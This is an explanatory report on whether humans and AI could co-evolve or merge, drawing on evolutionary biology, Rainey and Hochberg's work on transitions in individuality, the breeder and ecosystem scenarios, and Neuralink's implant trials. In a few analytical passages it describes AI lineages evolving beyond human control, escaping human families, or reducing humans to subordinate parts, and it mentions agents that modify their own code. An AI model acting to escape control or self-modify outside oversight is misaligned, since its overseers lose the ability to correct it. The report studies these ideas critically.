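# Can humans and AI co-evolve as one civilisation? Symbiosis, merging and the breeder scenario

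## What symbiosis, co-evolution and the breeder scenario mean

Carbon-silicon symbiosis is an informal name for a lasting close relationship between humans, whose biochemistry is based on carbon, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which run on silicon chips. People who use the phrase usually hope the two can develop together over generations as one civilisation, with neither replacing the other, but they disagree about much else. *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg's argument that humans and AI could one day function as a single evolutionary individual. Other proposals include joining people's minds to AI through tools or brain implants, forming a shared society of separate partners, and leaving humans to decide which AI systems to copy.

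Most of this discussion borrows its vocabulary from evolutionary biology, where the words have narrower meanings than in ordinary speech.

### Three readings of "one civilisation"

On the loosest reading, humans and AI systems are two populations that trade and cooperate, but either could carry on without the other. On a tighter reading, the two populations cannot do without each other, but they still reproduce separately, since people have children and new AI systems come out of data centres. On the tightest reading, humans and AI are one individual that reproduces as a whole, and nobody could trace human descent separately from AI descent.

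Biologists find the same degrees of union in nature. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* (Wilmsen and Kost, 2026) distinguishes two components of a living unit. The physiological component is the working body that feeds, grows and maintains itself. The evolutionary component is whatever lets the unit vary, pass on its traits and undergo selection as a whole. The Hawaiian bobtail squid and the luminous bacterium *Vibrio fischeri* have merged neither component, since each can survive alone. Some animals form one working body with microbes they need but pick them up afresh each generation, so the microbes keep their own line of descent. The pea aphid and its bacterium *Buchnera aphidicola* have merged both components. The bacteria pass only from parent to offspring, and the family trees of the two species match.

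The two kinds of merger require different tests. Biologists measure dependence by removing the symbiont, or replacing it with another strain, and observing how the host fares. They compare the partners' family trees to find out whether the two have become one lineage. Both tests can be applied to humans and AI, at least as thought experiments. Switching off every AI system would show how much people depend on them, but not whether particular AI systems are passed down through particular human families. Someone who can change chatbot provider in an afternoon is much less closely tied to one AI system than an aphid is to its symbiont.

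Dependence and shared descent tend to go together. In *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence*, Fisher, Henry and colleagues (2017) gathered experiments on 106 partnerships between hosts and bacteria in which researchers had removed the bacteria. Hosts that inherit their bacteria from a parent lost 52% of their fitness on average, compared with 21% for hosts that acquire them from outside. But there are exceptions in both directions. Aphids reliably pass on a defensive bacterium, *Regiella insecticola*, yet lose no appreciable fitness without it. The giant tubeworm *Riftia pachyptila* takes its bacteria from the sea in every generation and cannot live without them. Like the tubeworm, a human population that would collapse without AI could therefore still be a separate lineage.

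### Symbiosis and its kinds

Two partners can live closely together without both benefiting. The German mycologist Anton de Bary introduced the word "symbiosis" in the late nineteenth century for the persistent living together of unrelated organisms (Bosch, Blaser and colleagues, 2024, *A new lexicon in the age of microbiome research*). Biologists later divided symbioses by their effect on fitness, meaning success in surviving and reproducing.

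- **Mutualism** benefits both sides. Legumes house rhizobia, bacteria that supply them with nitrogen, and feed the bacteria in return.
- **Commensalism** benefits one side and leaves the other unaffected. A colony of *Staphylococcus aureus* living on a person can begin this way, according to *A realism-based approach to an ontological representation of symbiotic interactions*.
- **Parasitism** benefits one side at the other's cost. The rabies virus manipulates and exploits the mammals it infects, an example that the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* uses to make the point that a parasite need not be cleverer than its host.

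The boundaries between these kinds are not sharp. The same *Staphylococcus* colony can turn into an infection. *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium, raises the risk of peptic ulcers and of cancer in the lower stomach, but lowers the risk of oesophageal cancer and childhood asthma. *Common themes in nutrient acquisition by plant symbiotic microbes* treats these relationships as a continuum and advises strongly against using "symbiosis" as a synonym for "mutualism". The term "carbon-silicon symbiosis" therefore does not specify who benefits, and it would also cover a relationship in which AI was a parasite on humans or humans were parasites on AI.

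The biological terms are also hard to apply to humans and AI because biologists measure benefit by counting offspring. By that measure, chickens benefit greatly from their relationship with humans, but few people who ask whether AI is good for humanity have the birth rate in mind. A claim of mutualism between humans and AI therefore needs to state another measure of human benefit, such as health, freedom or control over one's own life, because writers who leave it unstated can reach almost any conclusion.

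Co-evolution means that two populations change over time, each in response to the other. Much of the change on the human side could be cultural, since people alter their habits and institutions far faster than selection alters their genes. The relationship need not be harmonious, since hosts and parasites also co-evolve.

### What natural selection requires

Change counts as evolution by natural selection only when certain conditions hold. In 1970, the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three principles, which *Evolution at the Origins of Life?* quotes in full: individuals vary, variants differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. The third principle implies copying, since there must be offspring to resemble the parents. None of the principles mentions DNA. Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*,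 accordingly describe selection as a process that can work on any material and starts wherever the minimal conditions hold. Each of these conditions has a fairly concrete counterpart in AI.

A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and anyone with the file that stores them can copy it exactly. This means a model can reproduce without reproductive organs if people copy it. Rainey (2023) makes this point in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* about personal AI devices, which could reproduce when someone transfers their contents to a new device.

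**Variation.** Developers produce variants of a model by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data). AI systems now produce variants too. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) discusses several examples, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents modify their own code, evaluate the results and keep the successful changes for later generations. This differs from genetic mutation, which is small, random and roughly reversible. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) observes that an AI system may design a descendant that has little in common with its parent after a single step.

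**Heredity.** A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines the resulting family tree strictly, with a pretrained model that has not been fine-tuned as the root and exactly one parent for every other model. In a broader sense, an AI lineage also includes systems that inherit code or design. Such lineages already exist in large numbers. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them, and traced how traits pass between related models and mutate. What a model learns can also pass directly to its descendants, as if a blacksmith's children inherited the muscles their parent built at work. Biologists call this Lamarckian inheritance.

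Differential success means that some AI models spread and others vanish. In Harris's model, an AI program's fitness is the amount of computing resources humans allocate to its descendants.

A standard result of evolutionary theory, the Price equation, shows how these ingredients combine. Let *z* be any trait, *f* the fitness of each type and *f̄* the average fitness of the population. In the form that Harris uses, the change in the average trait from one generation to the next is:

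Δz̄ = Cov(f/f̄, z) + Σ xₛ(z′ − z)

The covariance on the left measures selection: a trait becomes more common if its bearers leave more descendants. The sum on the right measures the difference between parents and their offspring, where *z′* is the expected trait of a type's offspring and *xₛ* is that type's share of the population after selection. If copying is perfect, the sum is zero. If the trait is fitness, the covariance term becomes the variance in fitness divided by average fitness, which can never be negative. Suppose two models start in equal numbers, and in each round one leaves a single copy and the other leaves three. Average fitness starts at 2 and the variance is 1, so average fitness rises by one half, to 2.5, in the first round. The more successful model then makes up three quarters of the population.

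In organisms the sum usually lowers fitness, because most mutations are harmful. In AI it can account for most of the change, because a designer (human or machine) alters each successor on purpose. Harris shows that, without further assumptions, fitness then need not rise. If each program designs one successor, fitness along that line can follow any path, including a decline towards zero. A series of improving models is therefore weak evidence of natural selection, since good engineering alone could explain it.

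Some AI systems fall outside the Darwinian scheme. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes systems that persist and accumulate improvements without reproducing, because their operators retrain and update them. Rainey thinks today's large language models broadly fit that description. The family trees of models on Hugging Face fit it less well, but the two views are compatible, because a company can update its main service while thousands of outside developers fine-tune copies of a released model.

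Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet. Boudry and Friederich argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that it becomes less so as agents with foresight direct it more. Lo and Zhao compare the speed of selection alone, selection with inherited learning, and a process in which AI agents also generate and test variants of themselves. In their mathematical model, selection alone can take arbitrarily long if the best-adapted type is rare at the start. Inherited learning removes that delay, and the third process is faster still, provided that learning is effective enough.

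### Transitions in individuality

Natural selection can also change what counts as an individual. In a transition in individuality, separate units become parts of one individual that reproduces as a whole. The standard example is the eukaryotic cell, the kind that makes up animals, plants and fungi. It began as an alliance between a bacterium and an archaean (a member of another group of microbes). The bacterium came to live inside the archaean, and its descendants are the mitochondria that supply our cells with energy.

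A change in how the bacterium reproduced turned two organisms into one. Once it passed only from a host cell to that cell's descendants, a bacterium that ruined its host also ended its own line. The partners' interests came to overlap, though never perfectly. Mitochondria, the bacterium's descendants, still carry remnants of its DNA, and selection can still favour a mitochondrial mutation that harms the larger organism. Mitochondria are usually inherited from only one parent, which helps to limit this conflict.

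Biologists disagree about when such a union is complete. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, treats a transition as a process with overlapping stages, in which a group forms, stays stable and then becomes more tightly organised. Bourke contrasts this with the view of Boomsma, another biologist, who dates the transition from the point when the parts commit themselves irreversibly. For mitochondria, that means living entirely inside the host and reproducing only along with it. Humans and AI could be partway through a transition on Bourke's account, but on Boomsma's even very deep entanglement would not count as one while they could still separate.

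In 2000, the biologist David Queller distinguished fraternal transitions, in which relatives unite, from egalitarian ones, in which unrelated partners unite. A multicellular body is a fraternal union. All its cells descend from one founding cell and carry the same genes, barring new mutations, so a skin cell that leaves no descendants loses nothing in evolutionary terms. The eukaryotic cell is an egalitarian union, and its founders had no such shared genetic interest. Each could already reproduce alone, and the open problem was how to make their offspring inherit the partnership. Any union of humans and AI would face the same problem, because the two share no genes. "Egalitarian" here means only that the partners are unrelated, not that they have equal power.

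A civilisation that reproduced as a whole would be something new even without AI. Rainey points out in the 2023 paper that honeybee colonies leave daughter colonies that resemble them, but human societies do not. One society may expand and displace another, as grey squirrels have displaced red ones in parts of the United Kingdom, but this is not reproduction. Some scientists think that human society is turning into a higher-level individual, a debate that *Human societal development* traces back to the mid-1990s. Rainey's objection seems stronger as long as nobody can point to a society's offspring. It also means that people and AI systems could share laws, work and a culture, and be one civilisation in the ordinary sense, without coming close to a transition in individuality.

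### Breeder, ecosystem and kept-producer scenarios

The breeder scenario comes from a paper that Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026 (abstract reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*). The paper is about evolvable AI, meaning AI systems that reproduce with heritable variation and spread according to how well they do. In the breeder scenario, humans set the criteria of success and control which systems reproduce. In the ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment and that control erodes. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) describes evolution in the ecosystem scenario as uncontrolled. Boudry's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) compares the two scenarios to domestication and blind evolution.

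Real cases may be hard to classify. On Hugging Face, a person decides each time which model to download and fine-tune, which looks like breeding, but no one sets the selection criteria for the whole site. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but warn that regulators will struggle to apply it without measurable thresholds.

In the breeder scenario that Müller and colleagues describe, humans are the breeders and AI systems are the stock. Some people take the phrase to mean the reverse, that machines would keep humans because they depend on humans to make and repair them. That idea goes back to the Victorian writer Samuel Butler, and this report calls it the kept-producer scenario. The breeder scenario requires AI systems that vary and inherit traits, whereas the kept-producer scenario could arise with machines that never evolve,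 as long as they depended on human makers and had enough power to keep them.

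## Humans and AI as a single evolutionary individual

Paul Rainey has probably made the most detailed case, across three papers, that humans and AI could become parts of a single individual that reproduces as a whole. The first paper, from 2023, describes how people and their AI devices could come to evolve in pairs. In the second, from 2025, Rainey and Michael Hochberg imagine a worldwide AI system that coordinates human life. The third, from 2026, is about when something that a lineage has made for itself can become part of a new individual. The AI system in the 2025 paper would not be enough to produce such an individual by the 2026 paper's standard.

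### Scaffolding

Explanations of new kinds of individual can easily become circular by assuming that groups already reproduce. Natural selection can act on groups only if they reproduce, but group reproduction is a complicated trait of the sort that biologists usually explain by natural selection.

Rainey's answer is scaffolding, meaning outside conditions that make a group reproduce and compete as a unit before it has its own means of doing so. Rainey gives the example of a pond where bacteria have used up most of the oxygen below the surface. Cells grow better at the surface, but they need reeds to hold on to. A single cell settles on each reed and grows into a mat, which eventually becomes too heavy and perishes. Cells from a surviving mat can then colonise the vacant reed and found a new mat like their own. The mats now vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, although no cell has evolved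 the ability to live in groups. Cells that divide fast but build short-lived mats tend to lose out to cells whose mats last longer.

Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell ran a laboratory version of this for Rainey's 2023 paper. They filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which differed only in whether they glowed red or green. An equal mixture looks yellow. Every 48 hours they discarded the 30 communities furthest from yellow and started two new communities from each of the other 30, using samples of about 100 cells. In a control experiment they chose the 30 survivors at random. After 35 rounds the control communities were all green, because green cells grow faster, while the communities selected for colour were still yellow.

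The experiment shows that selection among groups can override selection among the cells inside them. But the experimenters did all the copying to the end, so it does not show that the groups evolved to reproduce on their own. Rainey relies on mathematical models for that step. In these models, the two types of cell evolve interactions that restore the right mixture, and offspring communities keep resembling their parents even after the scaffold is gone. It also matters for what follows that nothing could move between wells and that half of the communities died in every round.

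### Families and their devices

Rainey doubts that whole human societies could go through such a transition. A government would have to sort people into groups, forbid them to migrate or have children outside their group, and split the successful groups in two. Someone would have to enforce these rules forever, because individuals would gain by breaking them.

A person and an AI device are a much easier case, because people already reproduce and software is easy to copy. Rainey's mechanism has four steps:

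1. Each person uses a device whose algorithms adapt to that person, so that human-AI pairs come to differ from one another.
2. A child inherits its parents' genes in the ordinary way and also receives a new device, onto which someone copies the contents of a parent's device. The child's pair therefore resembles the parent's pair.
3. The device affects how well its user does, for example by influencing health, travel or the choice of a partner. Some pairs leave more descendants than others.
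4. Selection then favours pairs whose two halves work well together, and each half becomes more dependent on the other.

The first three steps are Lewontin's conditions, applied to the pair. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that every girl receives a copy of her mother's AI assistant, and that of 100 women, 50 use version A and 50 use version B. Women with A raise 1.1 daughters on average and women with B raise 0.9, so the next generation has 55 women with A and 45 with B. The ratio of A to B grows by a factor of about 1.22 each generation, so A's share is 60% after two generations and 88% after ten. The calculation is the same whatever the reason A's users have more daughters. A might find them better doctors, or it might persuade them not to use contraception.

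The fourth step is less certain. Rainey notes that the AI depends on its user from the start, but the user does not at first depend on the AI. That could change if everyone has an assistant, because people who would cope badly without one would be at no disadvantage. Our ancestors probably lost the ability to make vitamin C in a similar way, while their diet supplied it. Selection on the pair could then remove human abilities without anyone intending it.

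Rainey sees little need to engineer this inheritance deliberately, since parents already hand down phones with their apps and subscriptions. But the reliable version would be a law requiring everyone to have an AI device and pass its contents to their children. Copying from one parent would probably work better than copying from two, for the same reason as with mitochondria. Rainey also worries that states or religious groups would tamper with the contents, and doubts that anyone could prevent such outside influence.

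This argument does not obviously apply only to AI. A family farm also passes from parents to children, differs from other farms and affects how many children survive, yet few biologists would call a farmer and a farm one organism. Rainey considers a similar objection about hammers and accepts that people and tools can also become dependent on each other. Rainey thinks AI differs because it learns from its user and responds at once. That could speed up the process, but learning is not one of Lewontin's conditions. Either a farmer and a farm also pass the test, or the test needs a further condition about how tightly the parts must fit together.

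### AI as an information centre

Rainey and Hochberg's 2025 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* starts from a different kind of AI, an imagined global system that is "diffuse in structure, nonreplicating, yet unified in function" (quoted in Bownds, 2025, *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*). Design, competition and economic pressure would favour systems that persisted and coordinated people well. Such an AI might modify its own code in response to feedback, but it would have no offspring.

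At the extreme, the AI would become an information centre that coordinates human behaviour, memory and decisions, while humans would supply reproduction, energy and bodies. Rainey and Hochberg compare this to the eukaryotic cell but also point out a difference, in a passage that C C posted on a science forum under the title *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025). The cell came from two lineages that could each already reproduce, whereas humans built AI, which makes it more like agriculture or language in that respect.

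The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology lists three early signs that Rainey and Hochberg see today. AI systems influence people's choice of partner, their careers and their access to education. People train AI, which then shapes how people behave. People who rely on AI for memory and decisions may also find it increasingly hard to do without it. All three are reasons to expect closer dependence, but they aren't evidence of shared descent, because they would look the same if children chose their AI providers regardless of what their parents had used.

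Rainey and Hochberg call the idea speculative. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), they also find it hard to predict whether such a transition would be adaptive, and they want people to steer it so that humans keep their agency.

### Products that stay, escape or return

Rainey's 2026 paper takes up the difference noted in the 2025 article. Biologists mostly explain new evolutionary individuals by the union of once-separate lineages. Rainey asks whether a transition could also begin within a single lineage, with something the lineage itself produced, and calls such transitions autogenic.

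Most things a lineage produces remain part of it or serve as its tools. When a cell accidentally copies a gene, the spare copy can evolve a new function, but it is still a gene in the same organism. Human languages change how people live and who prospers, but they depend on human speakers and have not created a new organism.

An ordinary cancer dies with its host, but in a few species, the cells of transmissible cancers can move to another animal and grow there. *Variation in natural infection outcomes and cancer cell release from soft-shell clams* explains that each of these cancers began in a single founder animal and outlived it. *De novo evolution of transmissible tumours in hydra* lists 14 known in the wild: one in dogs and their relatives, two in Tasmanian devils and eleven in clams, mussels and other bivalves. The dog cancer spreads mainly through mating and probably arose more than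 4,000 years ago.

The better-known devil cancer came from one female. *The devil in more detail* dates its origin to between 1982 and 1991 and reports that it has since split into four lineages. It spreads through bites, which are common when devils meet. *Transcriptomics of mussel transmissible cancer MtrBTN2 suggests accumulation of multiple cancer traits* reports that some local devil populations have declined by as much as 80%, and compares these cancers to parasites.

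A transmissible cancer is harmful even though it started as an animal's own tissue, and it may not become milder with time. In 2020, Patton and colleagues concluded that the Tasmanian devil cancer had settled into a stable state in which each case led to about one more. Stammnitz, Gori and Murchison (2024) rejected that conclusion in *No evidence that a transmissible cancer has shifted from emergence to endemism*, after finding errors in the genetic data and flaws in the method.

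An escaped lineage can also be brought back into a group. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* describes experiments in which mutant bacteria that exploited simple groups of cells came, under the right conditions, to found the next generation of groups, much as eggs or seeds do. A lineage that can spread only when its group reproduces loses everything if the group fails, whereas the devil cancer gains from any new host it can reach, whoever the host's parents were. So if AI came to spread independently of human families, having been made by humans would not guarantee its loyalty.

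### The three routes

Rainey applies these ideas to AI by distinguishing three routes.

On Route 1, the AI persists without replicating, as today's large language models broadly do. It affects which people do well, but they still reproduce as before, and the combination of human and AI has no offspring. A change in climate also affects who survives, without making humans and the climate one organism. The worldwide system that Rainey and Hochberg imagined also falls under Route 1, though Rainey treats such systems as possible scaffolds for a transition. If institutions let people reproduce only together with a particular AI system, that would be a borderline case, but still not a full new individual.

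Route 2 begins with AI lineages that replicate and evolve by themselves. Humans could form lasting partnerships with them, as hosts do with symbionts. The partners' interests might diverge, so the relationship would need a way to keep them aligned, such as punishing cheats or choosing partners carefully. If people stayed reliably paired with their AI partners over generations, selection could act on the partnership.

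Route 3 generalises the family devices of the 2023 paper. The AI becomes part of how a child develops, and a stable rule ensures that children receive an AI derived from their parents' AI. It does not have to be passed on through the egg or sperm. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate for a transition that begins inside a lineage.

Only Routes 2 and 3 could produce a new individual, because the human-AI combination can have parents and offspring of its own only on those routes. If a billion people use one AI system that a company keeps updating, their genes come from different parents but the AI part of every combination comes from the same source, so no combination descends from a particular earlier one. If each family instead hands down its own system, combinations do have lines of descent, and selection can favour some over others.

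The 2026 paper is also more pessimistic than its predecessor about what humans would become. Hochberg said in 2025 that the change need not be threatening, since the parts lost their autonomy in earlier transitions but more complex and stable forms of life resulted. In the 2026 paper, Rainey points out that the partners in the eukaryotic cell did not share control equally: one gave rise to the nucleus, while the other lost most of its genes and became the mitochondrion. Humans could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, and having created AI would not protect them. Both points can be true. But mitochondria, like chickens, have done well by the biologist's measure and few people would want their position, so Hochberg's point is little comfort to anyone who cares about the parts.

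### Slow generations, sideways spread and central ownership

Routes 2 and 3 are harder in practice than in theory, partly because human generations are long and AI models can change quickly. At 25 to 30 years per generation, the ten generations in the illustration would take 250 to 300 years. A developer that replaced its model every six months would release fifty versions in one 25-year generation, and the assistant a woman received as a child might be unrecognisable by the time she had children.

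Selection among groups can prevail even when change within each group is fast. It did in the experiment with red and green bacteria, which also kept dividing between transfers. But the experimenters destroyed half of the communities every two days, which is far stronger selection than any plausible difference in family size would produce.

Businesses might offer a way around the problem. They compete but rarely reproduce, because training people and transferring a structure costs so much. Rainey suggests that if a firm's routines and knowledge were stored in portable AI systems, someone could copy them to a new site, recruit new staff and produce a daughter firm resembling its parent. Schönfeldt develops the same idea in a short theoretical abstract, *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, and argues that market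 competition could start the transition without anyone intending it, and such firms could multiply in months.

However, each new firm would hire its people rather than inherit them, just as each giant tubeworm picks up its bacteria from the sea. Such a firm might well count as an evolving individual, but human and AI descent would remain separate. Rainey expects it to keep the people who comply with its AI-directed routines, which is worrying even if humans and AI never merge biologically.

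Sideways spread is a more serious difficulty, because people switch apps, copy their friends and follow advertising. In the illustration, suppose that half of all daughters ignore the assistant they inherit and choose between A and B by tossing a coin. A's share then levels off at about 55%. Or suppose that everyone inherits faithfully but B is more fun to use, and 2% of A's users switch to B every year. After 25 years about 40% of them have switched, and A's share of the new generation falls from 55% to 33%, even though its users have larger families. Such an assistant is closer to the devil cancer than to the mitochondrion, since it can spread while its users do worse.

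Rainey's remarks on microbes imply how strict the requirement is. Rainey writes that humans and their gut bacteria would evolve as units if babies got the bacteria only from their mothers and no others moved in afterwards. For AI, that would mean people using only a parent's system for life. The yellow communities suggest that less than perfect loyalty might be enough if selection were strong, but people's present habits are very far from that.

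The third difficulty is that companies own many of the most widely used systems and run them on their own computers. A child can inherit a parent's settings, saved conversations and subscription, which Rainey would count as a form of inheritance. But the company keeps the underlying model and can change it for every family on the same day or withdraw it. This removes much of the variation between families, leaving only small personal differences in how a shared product is set up and used. Central ownership therefore keeps most people on Route 1. Families could avoid this by running their own copies of openly released models, but they would still face slow generations and sideways spread.

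Rainey wrote in 2023 that transitions between humans and AI devices were "imminently realizable". That seems right about the copying, but no society yet requires people to inherit their parents' AI and keep it. Rainey acknowledges that the scaffold would consist of such rules, so the argument is best read as claiming that human-AI pairs would begin to evolve as units if a society enforced those rules for long enough.

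### What would count as evidence

Rainey's latest paper sets out how biologists could recognise a transition, which would require human-AI combinations to meet Lewontin's conditions as wholes. *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, stresses that the paper does not predict such a transition.

This suggests three measurements. Researchers could check whether the AI systems of parents and their grown children resemble each other more than those of strangers do, even among people of similar income, language and country. They could then test whether differences between the systems affect how many children people have. Finally, they could look at whether particular human traits and particular AI traits are passed down together, much as aphids and their bacteria have matching family trees. A positive result on the first alone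 would be unremarkable, since children also tend to share their parents' religion. Neither of Rainey's solo papers reports such data.

The idea has gained attention faster than evidence. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to the journal issue that carried Rainey's 2023 paper, places the proposal in a line of enquiry it describes as more speculative than the others. In September 2026 the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, held a working group on whether the merging of organisms is a good model for humans and AI. The institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* reports that the group plans a position paper and that Google paid for part of the meeting. Two of the meeting's four organisers also work at Google, which has a stake in how people think about AI.

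### Evolutionary and cognitive individuals

Even a successful transition in Rainey's sense might not produce anything that thinks as a unit. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) distinguishes an evolutionary individual, which is a unit of selection, from a cognitive individual, which is a system that can hold information about events, use it for many purposes and revise it over time. Many biological collectives are evolutionary individuals but not cognitive ones. The reverse is also possible, since a person with no children might become deeply integrated with an AI system without contributing to any new lineage. Shi offers this distinction as a supplement to Rainey and Hochberg's argument rather than a refutation.

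Shi ranks relations between people and AI on a five-level scale. At the second level, Shi uses "scaffolding" to mean support for a person's thinking, which is unrelated to Rainey's scaffolds.

| Level | Relation between person and AI | Shi's view of its status |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental use | The person could drop the AI without changing any habit of thought | Current tools |
| Cognitive scaffolding | The AI finds or organises information, while the person sets goals and judges the results | Common today |
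| Recurrent functional coupling | Each partner's next step regularly depends on the other's, in a lasting routine | Emerging |
| Partial informational integration | Shared records make the future of both depend on their joint history | Possible with AI agents |
| Constitutive cognitive integration | Both partners maintain, use and revise the same representations of events | Not established |

The strongest kind of integration on the scale requires more than dependence, since a driver may be lost without a navigation system that remains entirely external to the driver's thinking. To show such integration, researchers would need to find that a person's recollections change the AI's record and that the AI's retrieval measurably changes what the person later remembers or infers. The shared content would have to last between sessions and be usable in different kinds of task, such as planning and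 conversation. Shi also requires error-correction procedures that leave the human in control.

That last requirement makes Shi's test very different from Rainey's. Selection could act on a human-AI combination whichever partner was in charge, and Rainey thinks it might well be the AI. A combination in which humans played the role of the mitochondria could pass Rainey's test and fail Shi's, because the human could no longer reject or delete what the AI remembered. Shi describes the focus on representations as a theoretical choice, and someone who defined cognition differently could drop the condition about human control. But most people who hope to merge with AI presumably want to keep that control, so they would have little reason to welcome a union that passed only Rainey's test.

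## Joining human minds to AI: tools, implants and enhancement

People who hope to merge with AI mostly want it to happen in their own lifetimes. They are less interested in lines of descent than in cognitive integration, which means joining a person's thinking to an AI system so closely that the two work as one process. They have proposed doing this through better tools, brain implants, and changes to the brain itself.

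### The case for merging

AI is improving quickly, while human brains stay much the same. If this continues, people may become unable to follow what AI systems do, and there may be little they can do that AI cannot do better. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that strict limits on the technology would take unprecedented surveillance and coercion, and that people will need to fuse with machines faster to keep a grasp on the world. If people shared in AI's abilities, they would gain from each improvement instead of falling further behind.

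Merging might also prevent a conflict between humans and AI. Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote in his blog post *The Merge* (2017) that a merge is probably our best-case scenario. He reasons that two species that both want to dominate will fight, so everyone should prefer to be on one team. If some people hardly used AI, others relied on it all day and others had it wired into their brains, there would be no clear line between two camps.

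The idea is much older than today's AI. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, took the word "symbiosis" from biology and gave the example of the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it, neither of which can manage without the other. In his proposed partnership, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. At the time, getting an answer from a computer took too long for this to work. Licklider imagined trying to direct a battle by formulating a problem one day, seeing a programmer the next and getting the answer the following week, on twenty feet of paper.

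That part of the vision came true long ago. But Licklider did not expect the partnership to last, and thought machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does. He thought the partnership might last ten years, fifteen, or five hundred. Later advocates of merging want to make it permanent.

Elon Musk warned at a conference in 2016 that people could become something like house cats to a superior AI, and founded the implant company Neuralink the same year. In Tim Urban's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (2017), Musk argues that people with phones are already cyborgs, but that they can only send information as fast as they can type with two thumbs. The inventor Ray Kurzweil goes further in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He expects tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels to connect it to computers during the 2030s, and to multiply human intelligence enormously by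 2045. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a start-up that wants to get particles into the brain through the nose.

Altman wrote in 2017 that the merge had already begun, because phones tell us what to do and social media feeds determine how we feel. These are strange examples for an optimist to choose, because they show machines gaining influence over people rather than people keeping pace with machines. In a reply to Altman, Hudson (2017) was fairly sure that the merge had not started, and pointed out that merging assumes the machines will want to bring us with them.

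The argument that a continuum between humans and AI would prevent opposing camps is also weaker than it looks. Wealth is a continuum too, and the rich and the poor have still fought. AI systems with no human part would still exist at one end of the range, and if they were much more capable than everyone else, a blurred line between human and AI would do little to help.

### From electrode to command

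A brain-computer interface links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it. Nearly all the recent progress has been in reading brain signals.

Neurons communicate by firing electrical pulses about a thousandth of a second long, which an electrode can detect if it is close enough. Neuralink's implant has over 1,000 electrodes on threads finer than a human hair, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant*. A surgeon opens the skull and a robot sews the threads into the motor cortex, the region that controls movement. Neurons there still fire when a paralysed person tries to move a hand, even though the signal never reaches the muscles.

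The electronics count the pulses at each electrode over short intervals, which gives a list of numbers, *r*. In a simple decoder, software then calculates the cursor's velocity, *v*, as

v = Wr + b

where *W* is a table of weights for how far activity at each electrode should push the cursor sideways or up and down, and *b* is a constant. To find the weights, researchers ask the person to try to follow a moving target, record the neural activity, and choose the values that best reproduce the target's path. Many newer systems use a neural network in place of the table, but they still learn from examples of this kind.

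In a typing system that Mass General Brigham describes, each letter on a keyboard corresponds to a finger and a position (up, down or curled). The person attempts the movement, the computer translates the brain activity into letters, and a language model corrects the text by favouring likely sequences of words.

The software works from the movements a person attempts and has no access to their ideas. Vance, in LIFE magazine's *The Merge*, writes of Neuralink's first patient having AI "fused right into his brain", which considerably overstates the connection. The patient can move a cursor by trying to move it. If he opens a chatbot, it appears on the screen, as it does for everyone else.

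### Trials in late 2026

Neuralink's first patient was Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down and received the implant in January 2024. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) reports that Arbaugh controlled a cursor at 4.6 bits per second in the first research session and later reached 8.0, compared with about 10 for the company's engineers using a mouse. (A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options.) Between those two results, some of the implant's threads pulled out of his brain and his speed fell to about 2, but engineers made up the loss by changing the software.

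In Neuralink's first human patient, 80 to 85% of the implant's electrodes failed, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Musk estimated that about 400 of the 1,024 electrodes in the second patient were giving signals.

By January 2026 Neuralink had 21 participants. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), an enthusiastic account on a fan site, reports that one of them exceeded 10 bits per second within a week, and that people with ALS (a disease that progressively paralyses the body) had typed at up to 40 words a minute. The company is aiming for 140 words a minute, about the speed of conversation. It now has more than 30 participants, including seven in Britain, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*.

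In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed Neuralink to start a pivotal trial in people with ALS. The results could support an application to sell the device. Silverman, in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, cautions that the FDA has not approved the implant and that the company has not announced the trial's size or length. In a statement carried by Radio USA, Neuralink claimed that it had had no serious device-related adverse events, so it evidently did not count the loose threads as one.

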